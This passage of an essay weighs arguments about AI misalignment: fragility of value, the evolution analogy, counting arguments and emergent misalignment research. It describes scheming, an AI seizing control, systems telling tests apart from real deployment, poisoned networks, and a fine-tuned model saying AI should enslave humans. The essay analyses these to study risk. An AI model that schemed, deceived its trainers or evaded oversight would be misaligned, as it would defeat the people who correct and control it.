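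The result depends just as much on how the originator's values combine the two parts. If they multiply them, a future without variety is worthless by definition, as the sixth premise requires. The successor that ignores variety still keeps 71 per cent of the value if they add them instead. Yudkowsky's examples are attempts to convince us that human values multiply. Someone who thinks that a blissful experience repeated forever would be dull, but still worth a good deal, will reject the sixth premise. I know of no calculation that could settle this disagreement, because it is about what we care about.

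How far the successor goes also matters. If the successor that cares only about happiness starts from an even split and moves 10 units to happiness, leaving 60 and 40, the future is still worth 98 per cent of the best by the multiplying standard. At 90 and 10 it is worth 60 per cent, and at 99 and 1 it is worth 20 per cent. Most of the loss comes from the last 10 units, so stopping the successor at 90 and 10 would still save most of the value.

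### Successors that care about everything

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers only goals that omit something we care about. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that a goal might include everything we care about and still be simpler than our real values. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Their successor wants more of every attribute that the originator wants more of, but may trade them off at different rates.

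Such a successor ends up on the *frontier*, where nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. Cross and colleagues prove that some successor of this kind will reduce the originator's value to a given level if and only if the frontier contains a point that the originator rates that low. In the example of happiness and variety, the frontier includes 100 and 0, which the originator rates at zero because it multiplies the two. Cross and colleagues also describe a restaurant system whose goal rewards both the number of meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. For some such goals, the best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and satisfy nobody.

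They also prove that however small a disagreement we tolerate, and however rarely we allow larger ones, a successor's values can stay within those limits and still lead to the worst possible future. The proof takes the originator's values and adds a very narrow spike at the worst future, so that the successor likes that future best. In a small example, two trains approach a junction with two switches, which have four combined settings. The system that controls the switches agrees with the humans about three of the settings, but it gives the highest score to the fourth, which makes the trains collide.

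These results show that ruinous successors are possible but, as Cross and colleagues say, not how likely they are. The spike is artificial, and Cross and colleagues expect that the most natural sets of values that pass a strict test would serve people well. To estimate the probability of ruin, we would need to know which values the process that makes successors tends to produce.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that highly capable AI systems tend to cause catastrophe, not just that they could, when they have a fixed goal that depends only on outcomes. An untrained robot that moves at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless, while an extremely capable robot that pursues a randomly chosen goal may rearrange the world into something nobody would want. The paper gives conditions under which a capable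 enough system causes a catastrophe unless its designers convey an impractically large amount of information about what they want. But Marklund and colleagues have in mind settings where most outcomes are worth almost nothing and only a few are very good or very bad. Anyone who doubts that human value is fragile will doubt that assumption too.

A small mistake about what is worth wanting for its own sake can also lead to a large loss. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can stay at a useful stepping stone or move on to the real prize, after which it must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If its goal gives even a small reward for the stepping stone itself, the agent earns more reward on average by staying there forever. A miser who saves money for his old age and then never spends it makes the same mistake.

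### Faces without noses

Grace objects that the usual examples come from people trying to write down human values and forgetting an item, such as boredom or consciousness. That is like describing a face and forgetting to mention the nostrils. A system that learns from examples makes different mistakes. If it has seen enough faces, its idea of a face may be slightly wrong but will usually look very much like a face. Grace guesses that learned values would likewise be much closer to ours than written ones, at least in the sense that matters, whether they would destroy everything of worth.

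In the discussion that followed, one reader proposed testing this idea by finding the image that a trained network scores highest and checking whether it looks right to people. Researchers who have tried this without extra constraints have often got noise and strange repeating patterns. A network can recognise ordinary faces very well and still give its highest score to something that isn't a face. Today's image generators draw convincing faces, but they mainly produce images that resemble their training examples rather than search for the highest-scoring image. Grace's point is therefore stronger for successors that stay near familiar cases than for those that optimise as hard as the fourth premise says.

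John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, replied instead that the argument rests on our not knowing how to measure distance from human values, not on the claim that any distance at all is fatal. Two futures that look almost alike to an AI system may be very different to us, and vice versa. Another participant answered that learning systems seem good at picking up which things are alike, and that richer data should bring their concepts closer to ours. Wentworth agreed about concepts like trees but not about values, and added that we would have no way to check.

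By the end, Wentworth and his opponent were partly answering different questions. Wentworth wanted a guarantee, and compared himself to an engineer who doesn't think the survival of most earlier bridges is enough reason to build the world's longest one. His opponent wanted to predict what will probably happen, and a lack of guarantees doesn't show that ruin is likely.

It is also hard to know which examples to learn from, because people often act against their own values through weakness or error. Cross and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone does not reveal what an irrational agent prefers, so a learner must make assumptions about which actions are mistakes. This problem hardly arises with faces, since a photograph of a face is seldom a bad example of one.

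### What the successor does with its values

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks the question "is value fragile?" is incomplete. He treats fragility as a measure of how much worse the outcome gets if we slightly change what the most powerful actors want. That depends on how those actors act on what they want. People who agree completely about the values themselves can therefore disagree about whether value is fragile. They will say it is if they expect a single AI system to seize control and maximise its goal, but not if they expect many partly aligned systems to gain influence slowly, with people correcting them along the way.

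Turner also finds a gap in Yudkowsky's central sentence. If nobody inherits our values, nobody will optimise the future for them, but good things might still arise for other reasons, so it doesn't follow that the future will contain almost nothing we value. To close the gap, Turner suggests adding that a decent world by human standards takes resources, and that most other purposes are best served by using those resources differently. The same competition for resources drives the unmentioned attributes to their minimum values in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

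The method of choosing can make a large difference. A *quantilizer* is a proposed AI design that picks at random from a top fraction of its options instead of always taking the best. The successor described earlier, which loves one worthless future in every 10,000, almost certainly picks a worthless one if it searches 100,000 futures for its favourite. If it instead picks at random from the 1 per cent it ranks highest, it chooses among 1,000 futures, of which about ten are worthless, so the risk falls to about 1 per cent even though its values are just as flawed.

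Wentworth replied that we should still try to separate the values from what the successor does with them. Suppose a successor with changed values brings about the best future it can, judged by those values. We could ask which changes would leave that future nearly as good by the original values. An answer would be useful whether we expected one powerful AI system or many weak ones. Turner liked this version of the question, but Wentworth had conceded part of Turner's point by including the limits on what the successor can bring about.

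Grace notes that today's world is full of people, companies and political processes whose aims don't match broad human values, and that law, social pressure and individual campaigns keep correcting them. If AI systems gain influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether people can correct them faster than their influence grows. One reader replied that these checks work because no actor is much stronger than all the others, which may not last. Grace adds that even if slightly wrong values became permanent, we might still recognise the result as a wondrous utopia, though not the best one possible.

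### When a wonderful future falls short

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that even a utopia could miss most of the value within reach. They set the value of extinction at 0 and that of a *best feasible future* at 1. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A *eutopia*, or near-best future, has a value of at least 0.9, and a *mostly-great* future at least 0.5.

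Moorhouse and MacAskill define these quantities using gambles. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction. So anyone who values a pleasant future at 0.1 must prefer a one-in-five chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, to getting the pleasant future for certain. They admit that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious when put this way.

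Their test case is a future they call *common-sense utopia*. A hundred billion people live at any one time, free and wonderfully happy. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. This future could still have a serious flaw that its inhabitants never notice. Its population might be tiny compared with what was possible, even though a larger one would have been much better. It might treat conscious digital beings as property. People might fill it with blissful machines that lack friendship and knowledge, even though those things matter, or they might pursue friendship and knowledge even though only bliss matters. There is often no safe choice, because a future that is excellent on one moral view is a disaster on another.

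To explain how one flaw could destroy most of the future's value, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat that value as a product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. In their toy model, the factors are independent and every level of each is equally likely. Each factor averages 0.5, so with five factors the average value of the future is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth about 0.034, while one better than 99.9 per cent of them is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures reach half of that, or 0.24.

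This is the multiplying version of the happiness example with more parts. It depends on the same assumption about value, and on the factors being independent. If one cause, such as how wisely people deliberate, moved all five factors together, the average value would be about 0.17, and about 13 per cent of futures would be worth at least half as much as one in the top thousandth. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer individual wealth and personal well-being as examples of things that behave roughly like products. Someone whose life is going well except for severe depression may be far less happy than a list of their advantages suggests, but most people in that position wouldn't say that their lives were worth almost nothing.

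Moorhouse and MacAskill then ask which moral views make mostly-great futures hard to reach. They call a view *fussy* if it counts very few likely futures as mostly-great and *easygoing* if it counts many, assuming that humanity survives and that people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best.

Views on which value grows in proportion to resources are fussy. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all others, so even a civilisation that used every galaxy would miss most of the value unless it found those uses and devoted most of its resources to them.

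Other views set an upper limit on value. If the limit applies to the whole universe, humanity can add only a tiny amount, because the universe probably contains a vast number of other civilisations. Over so small a range, value again grows roughly in proportion to resources. If the limit applies to the difference humanity makes, and is low enough to approach, the result depends on how the view combines good and bad things. A view that totals them separately, with a limit on each total, is fussy about bad things. A huge civilisation may get close to the limit for good things, but even a tiny proportion of suffering in it adds up to a large total.

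A view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit is easygoing. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible, partly because it implies that a future where a million galaxies of good things exactly balance a million galaxies of bad ones is no better than extinction, but that adding a single common-sense utopia around one star would make it mostly-great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to have ruled out easygoing views, and the verdict depends partly on how one handles uncertainty between views. In one of their examples, someone gives equal credence to three views, on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The simple average is about 0.53, just enough for the utopia to count as mostly-great. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this way of averaging because the weight it gives to views with no upper limit on value depends on the size of the universe. When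 astronomers began to realise, in about the 1920s, that the reachable universe is over a billion times larger than they had thought, anyone who averaged this way would have had to cut the weight of those views to less than a billionth of what it had been. This is a good objection to the method, but it doesn't show that the fussy views are true.

Even if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, their conclusion gives limited support to the bleak argument. Yudkowsky predicts a future whose loss nobody would mourn. Common-sense utopia might be worth very little compared with a best feasible future, but its loss would still be a tragedy for a hundred billion happy people. The target they describe is also just as hard for the originator to hit. They warn that a society that preserved typical early 21st-century values might miss vast amounts of moral progress, so a successor that departs from those values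 could end up closer to a eutopia than one that copies them exactly.

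## Check the argument from evolution

Slightly wrong values can ruin a future if a successor optimises it hard enough, but to learn how often successors end up with such values, we have to look at the processes that make them. Defenders of the bleak argument often cite natural selection, which for hundreds of millions of years favoured animals that left more descendants, yet produced people who use contraception.

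### What selection favours

The simplest measure of an animal's evolutionary success is the number of offspring it leaves. But its relatives carry copies of its genes too, so biologists often use *inclusive genetic fitness*, which W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964. It counts the offspring an individual raises by its own efforts, plus the extra offspring its relatives raise because of its help, weighted by *relatedness*. Relatedness is roughly the chance that a relative carries a copy of the same gene through recent shared descent. It is one half between parent and child, one half on average between full siblings, and one quarter between half-siblings.

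A gene that makes its carriers help a relative tends to spread if

*rB* > *C*

where *r* is the relatedness, *B* is the number of extra offspring the relative raises and *C* is the number the helper gives up. Suppose a gene leads a woman to have one child fewer so that she can help her sister raise three more. The sister's three count as 3 × ½ = 1.5, which is more than 1, so the gene spreads.

A gene variant spreads at the expense of its rivals when its carriers leave more surviving offspring. If carriers of one variant leave four each and carriers of another leave three, and the two variants start out equally common, the first will make up 88 per cent of the population after seven generations. This happens whether or not the animals know or care about genes.

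### The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares call the fourth chapter of their book "You Don't Get What You Train For". The *IABIED Book Review* retells its story of two aliens who try to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. The first reasons that selection has favoured only fitness, so humans will eat only what nourishes them and have sex only to have children. The second expects humans to have many drives that usually accompanied fitness, such as a taste for good food and love for their families, and to want those things for their own sake. The second alien is right, because people went on eating sucralose and using contraception after they understood inclusive fitness.

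Yudkowsky had asked years earlier, in *Thou Art Godshatter*, why selection didn't produce creatures that care only about fitness. Such a creature would have to understand fitness and work out which foods and mates serve it, and a mistake could kill it. An animal that likes sweet things can do well without understanding fitness. In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, he compares the resulting drives to a toaster, which won't redesign itself if someone tries to cram in a whole loaf. Our taste for sugar, fat and salt likewise didn't change when ice cream came along.

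One reply is that most people want children, so selection can't have failed completely. Yudkowsky and Soares answer it in *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to their book. They argue that people compete much harder for promotions than for chances to donate to sperm banks, which have to pay their donors, and that most tyrants never tried to use their power to have thousands of children.

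Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery. The child keeps the same personality, never falls ill and lives much longer. They expect that once the treatment had proved safe and cheap, nearly all parents would want it for their children. If so, parents love their children but are largely indifferent to whether those children carry their genes, and better technology will eventually let them have children who don't.

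Yudkowsky and Soares predict something similar for AI. If an AI system ends up caring about kindness in the way people care about genetic fitness, they expect it will eventually invent things that are to kindness what contraception is to reproduction. It will then pursue what they call "a pointless shadow" of what people wanted.

Soares separates two claims in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). The modest one is that people don't literally optimise for fitness and often trade it off against other things. To show this, he asks whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. Someone who cared only about fitness would gladly agree. The strong claim is that if an AI's aims included goodness in the way our values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Soares grants that this claim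 is more open to argument.

The evidence for the modest claim is overwhelming. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* points out that every animal supports it, though most do so trivially because they have no concept of fitness. The strong claim needs evidence from a species powerful enough to get what it wants without leaving descendants. Humans are the only candidate we know of, and they have not yet abandoned their genes. The treatment that would let them do so is hypothetical, though it's easy to believe that parents would accept it.

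### Does selection have an aim to betray?

Kaj Sotala, a writer on psychology and AI, objected in 2023 that selection never aimed at fitness. Light-coloured peppered moths were once the norm in England because birds found them harder to see. When factory soot blackened some cities, dark moths did better, and when the air cleared, light ones did better again. Sotala says that selection favoured a particular colour each time, and that fitness only measures how strongly it did so. Selection doesn't even reliably raise a population's average fitness. If some bushes evolve trunks, they shade their neighbours and take over, but once every plant is a tree, each spends so much energy on its trunk that it produces less fruit than the bushes did.

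People have largely kept the traits that selection favoured in humans, such as caring for their children, which most parents still do. Sotala also doubts that contraception broke an old link between sex and descendants. Foragers have long limited their families by infanticide or neglect. Two anthropologists who studied the Ayoreo of Bolivia recorded 141 births, of which 54 ended in infanticide. A baby has always needed someone who wanted to keep it alive, so a desire for sex was never enough to leave descendants. On this view, people have always weighed children against other things and still do, now in richer surroundings. Sotala takes this as weak evidence that trained values might last too, especially if developers always reward the same thing.

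One reader replied that the colour of moths isn't arbitrary. Selection favours dark moths in a sooty city because they survive and reproduce better there, so it is reasonable to call survival and reproduction the target. The reader agreed that our old drives persist, and said this was the point of the analogy, since the same drives have different effects in a new environment. Sotala accepted this much. He rejected the stronger conclusion that trained aims will by default move unrecognisably far from what developers intended, saying that human history doesn't show a change that large.

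Soares agrees that evolution can't want anything, but this doesn't reassure him. An AI system might conclude that people's wishes were too confused to count as clear goals, and it might not care about them even if they were clear. This is a fair warning about how a successor could treat us. But selection has no values for us to betray, so our departure from what it favoured can only show how well selection transmits what it selects for.

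### Eight billion people

Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), argues that evolution passed on its goal very well. He measures success by the number of copies of a species' genes, and puts humans more than ten thousand times above a typical great ape species. He adds that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of clever animals that died out, and we don't. This second argument is weaker, as he partly acknowledges, because a species that had died out this way could not observe its own extinction.

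A commenter replied that selection doesn't favour genes for being numerous, only for becoming more common relative to their rivals. For example, a gene might slightly help its carriers to reproduce but make every member of the species, carrier or not, reproduce slightly less. It would spread through the whole species even if it drove the species to extinction. A second participant objected that by this measure a gene would be a complete success if it reduced a population from a million to ten, as long as all ten carried it, though most people would call that a failure. Cannell answered that species also compete with each other, so a gene that harms its whole species may fail in the long run. He thinks this puts pressure on species to evolve defences against such genes.

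The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives figures that support either side, depending on what we count:

| What we count | What we find | Verdict on selection |
|---|---|---|
| People alive | 8.2 billion in 2024 | An enormous success |
| Expected future numbers | A peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then a slow fall | A success that may not last |
| Births per woman | 2.3 worldwide, down from 3.3 in 1990, and below 2.1 in more than half of all countries | A partial and growing failure |
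| Descendants people have, compared with how many they could have | Nearly everyone has far fewer | A failure |

A rate of about 2.1 births per woman keeps a population steady in the long run where few children die. South Korea's rate was 0.72 in 2023, according to its statistics office. If it stayed there and nobody moved in or out, each generation would be about a third the size of the one before.

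Another commenter pointed out that people who want few children leave few descendants, so others will inherit the world. Suppose 95 people in 100 belong to couples who have 1.5 children each, the other five belong to couples who have four, and all the children take after their parents. After three generations each group would have 40 people, and after five the second group would outnumber the first by about seven to one. But children often don't take after their parents in this respect, and customs can change within a generation. Someone who replied in the same discussion made this point, and doubted that selection is fast enough to matter.

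Cannell's count is the right way to measure whether humans have survived, and so far they have. But we can't use it to predict what people will do once they can have healthier children without DNA, because nobody has had that choice. His example also differs from the future that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Natural selection still acts on people who ignore it, as long as they reproduce through genes, so it can slowly undo a change that leaves fewer descendants. A developer who loses control of an AI system may not get a second chance to correct it.

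### What a genome can teach a brain

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope rejects the comparison between evolution and training. The comparison is used to predict that an AI's abilities will suddenly increase without its good behaviour keeping up, as is supposed to have happened with humans. He argues that this happened to humans for reasons specific to evolution. Animals learn throughout their lives, but most of what a generation learns is lost when it dies, and the balance of genes in the population changes only slightly. Once people could pass on much more of what they learned, their abilities grew far faster than selection could change their genes. An AI developer adjusts the trained system directly, so training has no comparable loss of learning that could be fixed to produce a similar jump.

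The genome is also too small to spell out what an adult will want. Its three billion or so letters could fit into 750 megabytes. By one rough estimate, only 7.5 of those megabytes describe how to wire the brain, which has about 100 trillion connections. Storing even one byte for each connection would take about 13 million times as much space. The genome therefore supplies some basic rewards and a way of learning, and experience fills in the rest. On this view, a person loves ice cream because she ate it, her brain rewarded her, and she learned to want more, not because she misapplied a lesson from the savannah.

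According to a summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope adds that our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, so selection could not have tied their rewards to it. But AI systems encounter human values throughout training and can form a concept of them.

The second alien might answer that people have had the concept of fitness for decades and it has changed hardly anyone's wants, so an AI system could likewise understand our values without sharing them. But people got the concept only after selection had shaped their rewards. We can't learn from the human case what would have happened if our ancestors had understood fitness while selection was favouring those who cared about it. We need evidence from trained systems to answer Pope.

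Other critics, like Boudry, prefer to compare training with breeding. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* makes this comparison in reply to the book's fourth chapter. MacAskill, in his review of the book, lists what developers can do that evolution couldn't. They can shape a single mind throughout its training, look at some of its internal workings, discourage any desire for power, and watch how it behaves in many settings, including some designed to expose bad behavior.

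A defender of the book replied that the evolution analogy supports only one of the book's premises, that the link between what a process rewards and the goals it produces is complicated. The book argues separately that some complications will stay hidden until it is too late. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if all the problems were visible early and easy to solve, they would say only that "if any fool builds it, everyone dies".

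Another reader doubts that breeding is a good comparison, because a breeder's dogs never gain power over the breeder. People went from having few options to being able to remake their surroundings, and an AI system might make a similar jump. Developers can hardly test how it would behave if it ruled the world, because it would either know the test was fake or really be in charge. The objection is serious, but it is about power and testing, and we can't infer from the history of contraception how a well-tested system would behave.

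### Why mothers and babies disagree about milk

Parents and children can have conflicting interests even when inheritance works perfectly. The biologist Robert Trivers explained why in *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974). Suppose that nursing a baby for another month would add *B* to its chance of surviving to have children, but subtract *C* from a future full sibling's chance. The mother is equally related to both, so selection favours mothers who stop nursing when *C* exceeds *B*. The baby is twice as related to itself as to its sibling, so selection favours babies who demand milk until *C* exceeds 2*B*.

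If the extra month raises the baby's chance by 4 percentage points and lowers the sibling's by 6, the mother does better to stop, because the loss exceeds the gain. But the sibling's 6 points count as only 3 for the baby, so the baby does better if she carries on. If the sibling will have a different father, its relatedness to the baby falls to one quarter, and the baby gains as long as the cost to the sibling is less than four times the baby's benefit.

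A daughter can resist weaning even though no gene has been miscopied. She may carry every gene that led her mother to wean her, and she will probably wean her own baby. The same genes can favour opposite behaviour in the two because one is the parent and the other is the child.

Trivers extended this to upbringing. A parent's genes benefit whenever one child helps another and the sibling gains more than the helper loses, but the helper's genes benefit only if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. We should therefore expect parents to urge their children to be more generous to their siblings than the children want to be, and the children to resist. Trivers thought that some of these quarrels are conflicts between the parent's biology and the child's, although people tend to see them as conflicts between culture and the child's nature.

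These are conflicts of genetic interest, not necessarily of values. A tired mother who weans her baby isn't thinking about its future siblings' survival. The conflict is also limited, since mother and baby disagree only when nursing harms future siblings between one and two times as much as it helps the baby, and the mother can always stop nursing. Still, perfect inheritance isn't a safe baseline, because ordinary successors depart from it too. Relatedness to direct descendants also halves with each generation, falling to 1/1,024 after ten, so anyone who values the far future must value something about it other than their own genes.

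### The departures we are glad of

In *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow* (2008), Yudkowsky asks how a process as cruel and stupid as natural selection could have produced creatures capable of love. Selection favoured mothers who loved their children because children carry their mothers' genes. But mothers also love adopted children, and they love their children for their own sake rather than for their genes.

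*Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of the supplement to the 2025 book, describes friendship as a distant remnant of our ancestors' need for allies. It suggests that friendship, romantic love and family love merged into a general kindness because evolution took shortcuts. Fairness may have a similar history. People who dealt fairly with their neighbours probably kept more allies, but many of their descendants also want fair treatment for strangers who can never repay them.

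We think much of this is among the best things about us, even though it is as wasteful as eating sucralose if judged only by what selection favoured. Many people also think highly of contraception, the standard example of evolution's failure, because it lets them choose how many children to have. So by our own standard, some departures from what a process favoured are great improvements.

But we are the successors here, and Carlsmith's suffering-maximisers would be pleased with their origins too. Our approval of love is therefore very weak evidence about whether the next departure will be good by an impartial standard, and even weaker evidence about whether it will be good by ours. Yudkowsky can be grateful for love and still fear AI without contradicting himself, because in his analogy people take the place of natural selection. A machine that had departed as far from our wishes as we have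 from fitness might be just as happy about it.

The analogy looks different if we compare ourselves with our ancestors instead of with natural selection. A woman who gathered food 50,000 years ago probably loved her children, liked sweet fruit, kept friends and worried about what they thought of her. Contraception might have surprised her, but she would have recognised most of what people still want. Far less has changed by her standards than by the standard of fitness, though her descendants also have brains very similar to hers. An AI developer is like the woman in having values that a successor could fail to share, but like natural selection in shaping that successor by rewarding what it does.

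## Check the argument from training against how AI models turn out

Pope replied to the evolution analogy that AI systems encounter human values throughout training. A language model's training starts with its adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, set at random. In *pretraining*, developers have the model guess each next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, and adjust the parameters to improve its guesses. Someone guessing the next word of a ransom note would do better if they knew what kidnappers want, and a model likewise improves by picking up patterns in what people want and how they try to get it. The resulting *base model* can continue many kinds of text, including ransom notes and sermons, with equal ease.

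Developers then *fine-tune* the base model, training it further on narrower material. They give it examples of how a helpful assistant answers. They also have people or other models score answers it writes, and make the high-scoring kinds more likely. When the model goes into use, developers usually add a *system prompt*, a standing instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant" that comes before anything the user types.

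By then the model has strong dispositions. It answers politely, refuses some requests and tries to finish its tasks.

### Many aims fit the same record

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end. When the researchers moved it, the program still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. The *IABIED Book Review* explains that "go to the coin" and "go to the end of the level" earned identical scores in training, and that "go to a round thing" would have earned the same score.

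The *counting argument* generalises from such cases. Many sets of aims would have produced the same good training record, and the developers intended only a few of them, so the trained system probably has aims they didn't intend.

Carlsmith applied this to *scheming*, in which an AI system behaves well during training only to preserve other aims until it can act on them. A system that wants to help people will score well by helping, but a system with almost any other aim can also score well by helping for now, if it understands its situation. Carlsmith concluded that, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer. He prefers a weaker version of the argument, which he admits is "not especially principled", that the possibility deserves substantive weight because there seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer.

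Yudkowsky and Soares are much more confident, even though they say we can hardly predict what an AI system will want. The *IABIED Book Review* compares this to a lottery, where we have no idea which number will win but can be almost certain it won't be ours.

### The same count would rule out learning

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that this reasoning proves too much when applied to ordinary neural networks, the kind of program that includes language models. A network *overfits* if it memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. There are vastly more ways to do badly on new examples than to do well, so the same reasoning implies that almost every trained network should overfit.

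One of their examples is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign an answer to every problem. The network was trained on only 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 of the assignments get all 992 right, and the proportion of these that also get most of the other problems right is too small for standard software to calculate. Yet networks trained this way learn to solve addition problems that weren't in their training data.

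Networks can also fit their training examples and still do badly on new ones. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced such "poisoned" networks by rewarding them for failing on a separate set of examples. In one task with two possible answers, these networks got nearly all the training examples right but scored below 53 per cent on new ones, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but ended at a network that scored 98.5 per cent on new examples.

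Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. This works for the faces of a die because manufacturers make dice fair. If we applied it to every position a die could come to rest in, we would expect dice to balance on their corners.

The principle can even contradict itself. A forum post from May 2026, *counting arguments in ai safety*, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random *chord*, a straight line joining two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we pick its two ends at random. It is 1/2 if we pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at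 random inside the circle. No answer is correct until we know how the chord is picked. Similarly, we can't say how likely good aims are without knowing how training selects them.

In the discussion, the post's author adds a parallel from biology. Of all the possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs. But natural selection doesn't pick DNA sequences at random, and plenty of intelligent animals have legs. A lottery is different because its organisers give every ticket the same chance.

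### Weighting the possibilities

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who defends some counting arguments, thinks the overfitting parallel is wrong to count behaviours instead of the parameter settings that produce them, because training adjusts parameters. Many settings can produce the same behaviour, and simple behaviours tend to be produced by more settings.

Suppose a tiny network has 20 switches. It follows a simple rule whenever five of them are in particular positions, whatever the positions of the other 15, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings produce that rule. A thousand complicated rules fit the training examples equally well, but each requires all 20 switches to be in particular positions, so only one setting produces it. If training picked at random among the settings that fit, it would pick one that produces the simple rule 97 per cent of the time.

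Real networks seem to favour simple rules too. The number of possible rules grows exponentially with their complexity, but *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023) finds that the networks' bias towards simple rules is strong enough to counteract that growth.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates how much room a trained network takes up. This is the probability that parameters drawn at random, as they are before training, would land in a region around the network where its behaviour hardly changes. For one small language model, it is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. Such numbers are useful mainly for comparison. A poisoned image classifier took up less room than an ordinary one, which fits the idea that training tends to find networks that take up more room. Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close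 their estimates are to the truth, and they say more research is needed to confirm or refute any particular version of the idea.

A weighted count therefore needn't predict overfitting, so the parallel need not refute this form of the counting argument. But the large number of bad aims is no longer enough to support a bleak conclusion. In the example of the 20 switches, if 100 unintended aims each need ten switches in particular positions, each has 1,024 settings. If the intended aim needs 12, it has 256 settings and training finds it about once in 400 tries. If it needs only three, training finds it 56 per cent of the time. Nobody knows the real figures for aims, and Hubinger has said that we don't understand the space of parameters well enough to count in it effectively.

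Some people think unintended aims are still more likely after weighting. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that a capable enough system with almost any aim would do best to behave well during training, so good behavior in training is consistent with nearly every aim. A design that takes its aim from whatever is available may also be simpler than one that specifies helpfulness. The commenter granted that deception takes extra computation, because the system has to keep track of both the truth and its story. They also granted that counting is negligible evidence of doom if we have other reasons to think scheming isn't realistic.

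Another participant pointed to a later CoinRun result. When the researchers moved the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training levels, the program learned to go to the coin. A vast number of strange aims would also have fitted those levels, but training didn't produce them.

In his own reply, Carlsmith imagines a man called Bob, who eats out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, we should guess that he went to a Chinese restaurant. Then we learn that he spent another day at one of the city's 100 golf courses rather than one of its 1,000 cinemas. Bob evidently doesn't choose by numbers alone, but we have learned little about what he likes to eat. Similarly, we know that training favours networks that do well on new examples, but a schemer might do well on them too.

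This is a good reply to Belrose and Pope's conclusion that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Refuting an argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is rare. They also need evidence about what training favours, and their essay only sketches it. For example, they say networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices subtle signs that it could escape.

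The counting argument shows that a good training record leaves a system's aims uncertain, but not that good aims are "vanishingly unlikely". One person who defended counting in the discussion of the 2026 post gave a random superintelligent network practically no chance of being friendly. They raised this to about 20 per cent for a network pretrained in the usual way, and to perhaps 50 per cent after further training. They made up these numbers for illustration, but their estimate depended almost entirely on what they believed about training.

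### When narrow training changes broad behaviour

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies computer code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. They then asked it a selected set of open-ended questions about other things. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, such as the claim that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*.

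They also tried examples in which the user asks for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, but the model's other answers didn't become misaligned. So the model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant who would secretly supply bad code, as well as how to write it.

This gives the bleak argument some support, because a narrow change in training produced a broad departure that nobody would have predicted from the examples alone. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules to find one that taught a model the narrow task equally well with less of the broad damage. They found no strong examples.

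But the departure depends partly on what the model had already learned, so it isn't like a random draw from all possible aims. Zhang and colleagues describe it as broad but uneven, since a model may answer some questions badly and others well. They found that a model's internal activity when it read a question *before* the narrow training helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

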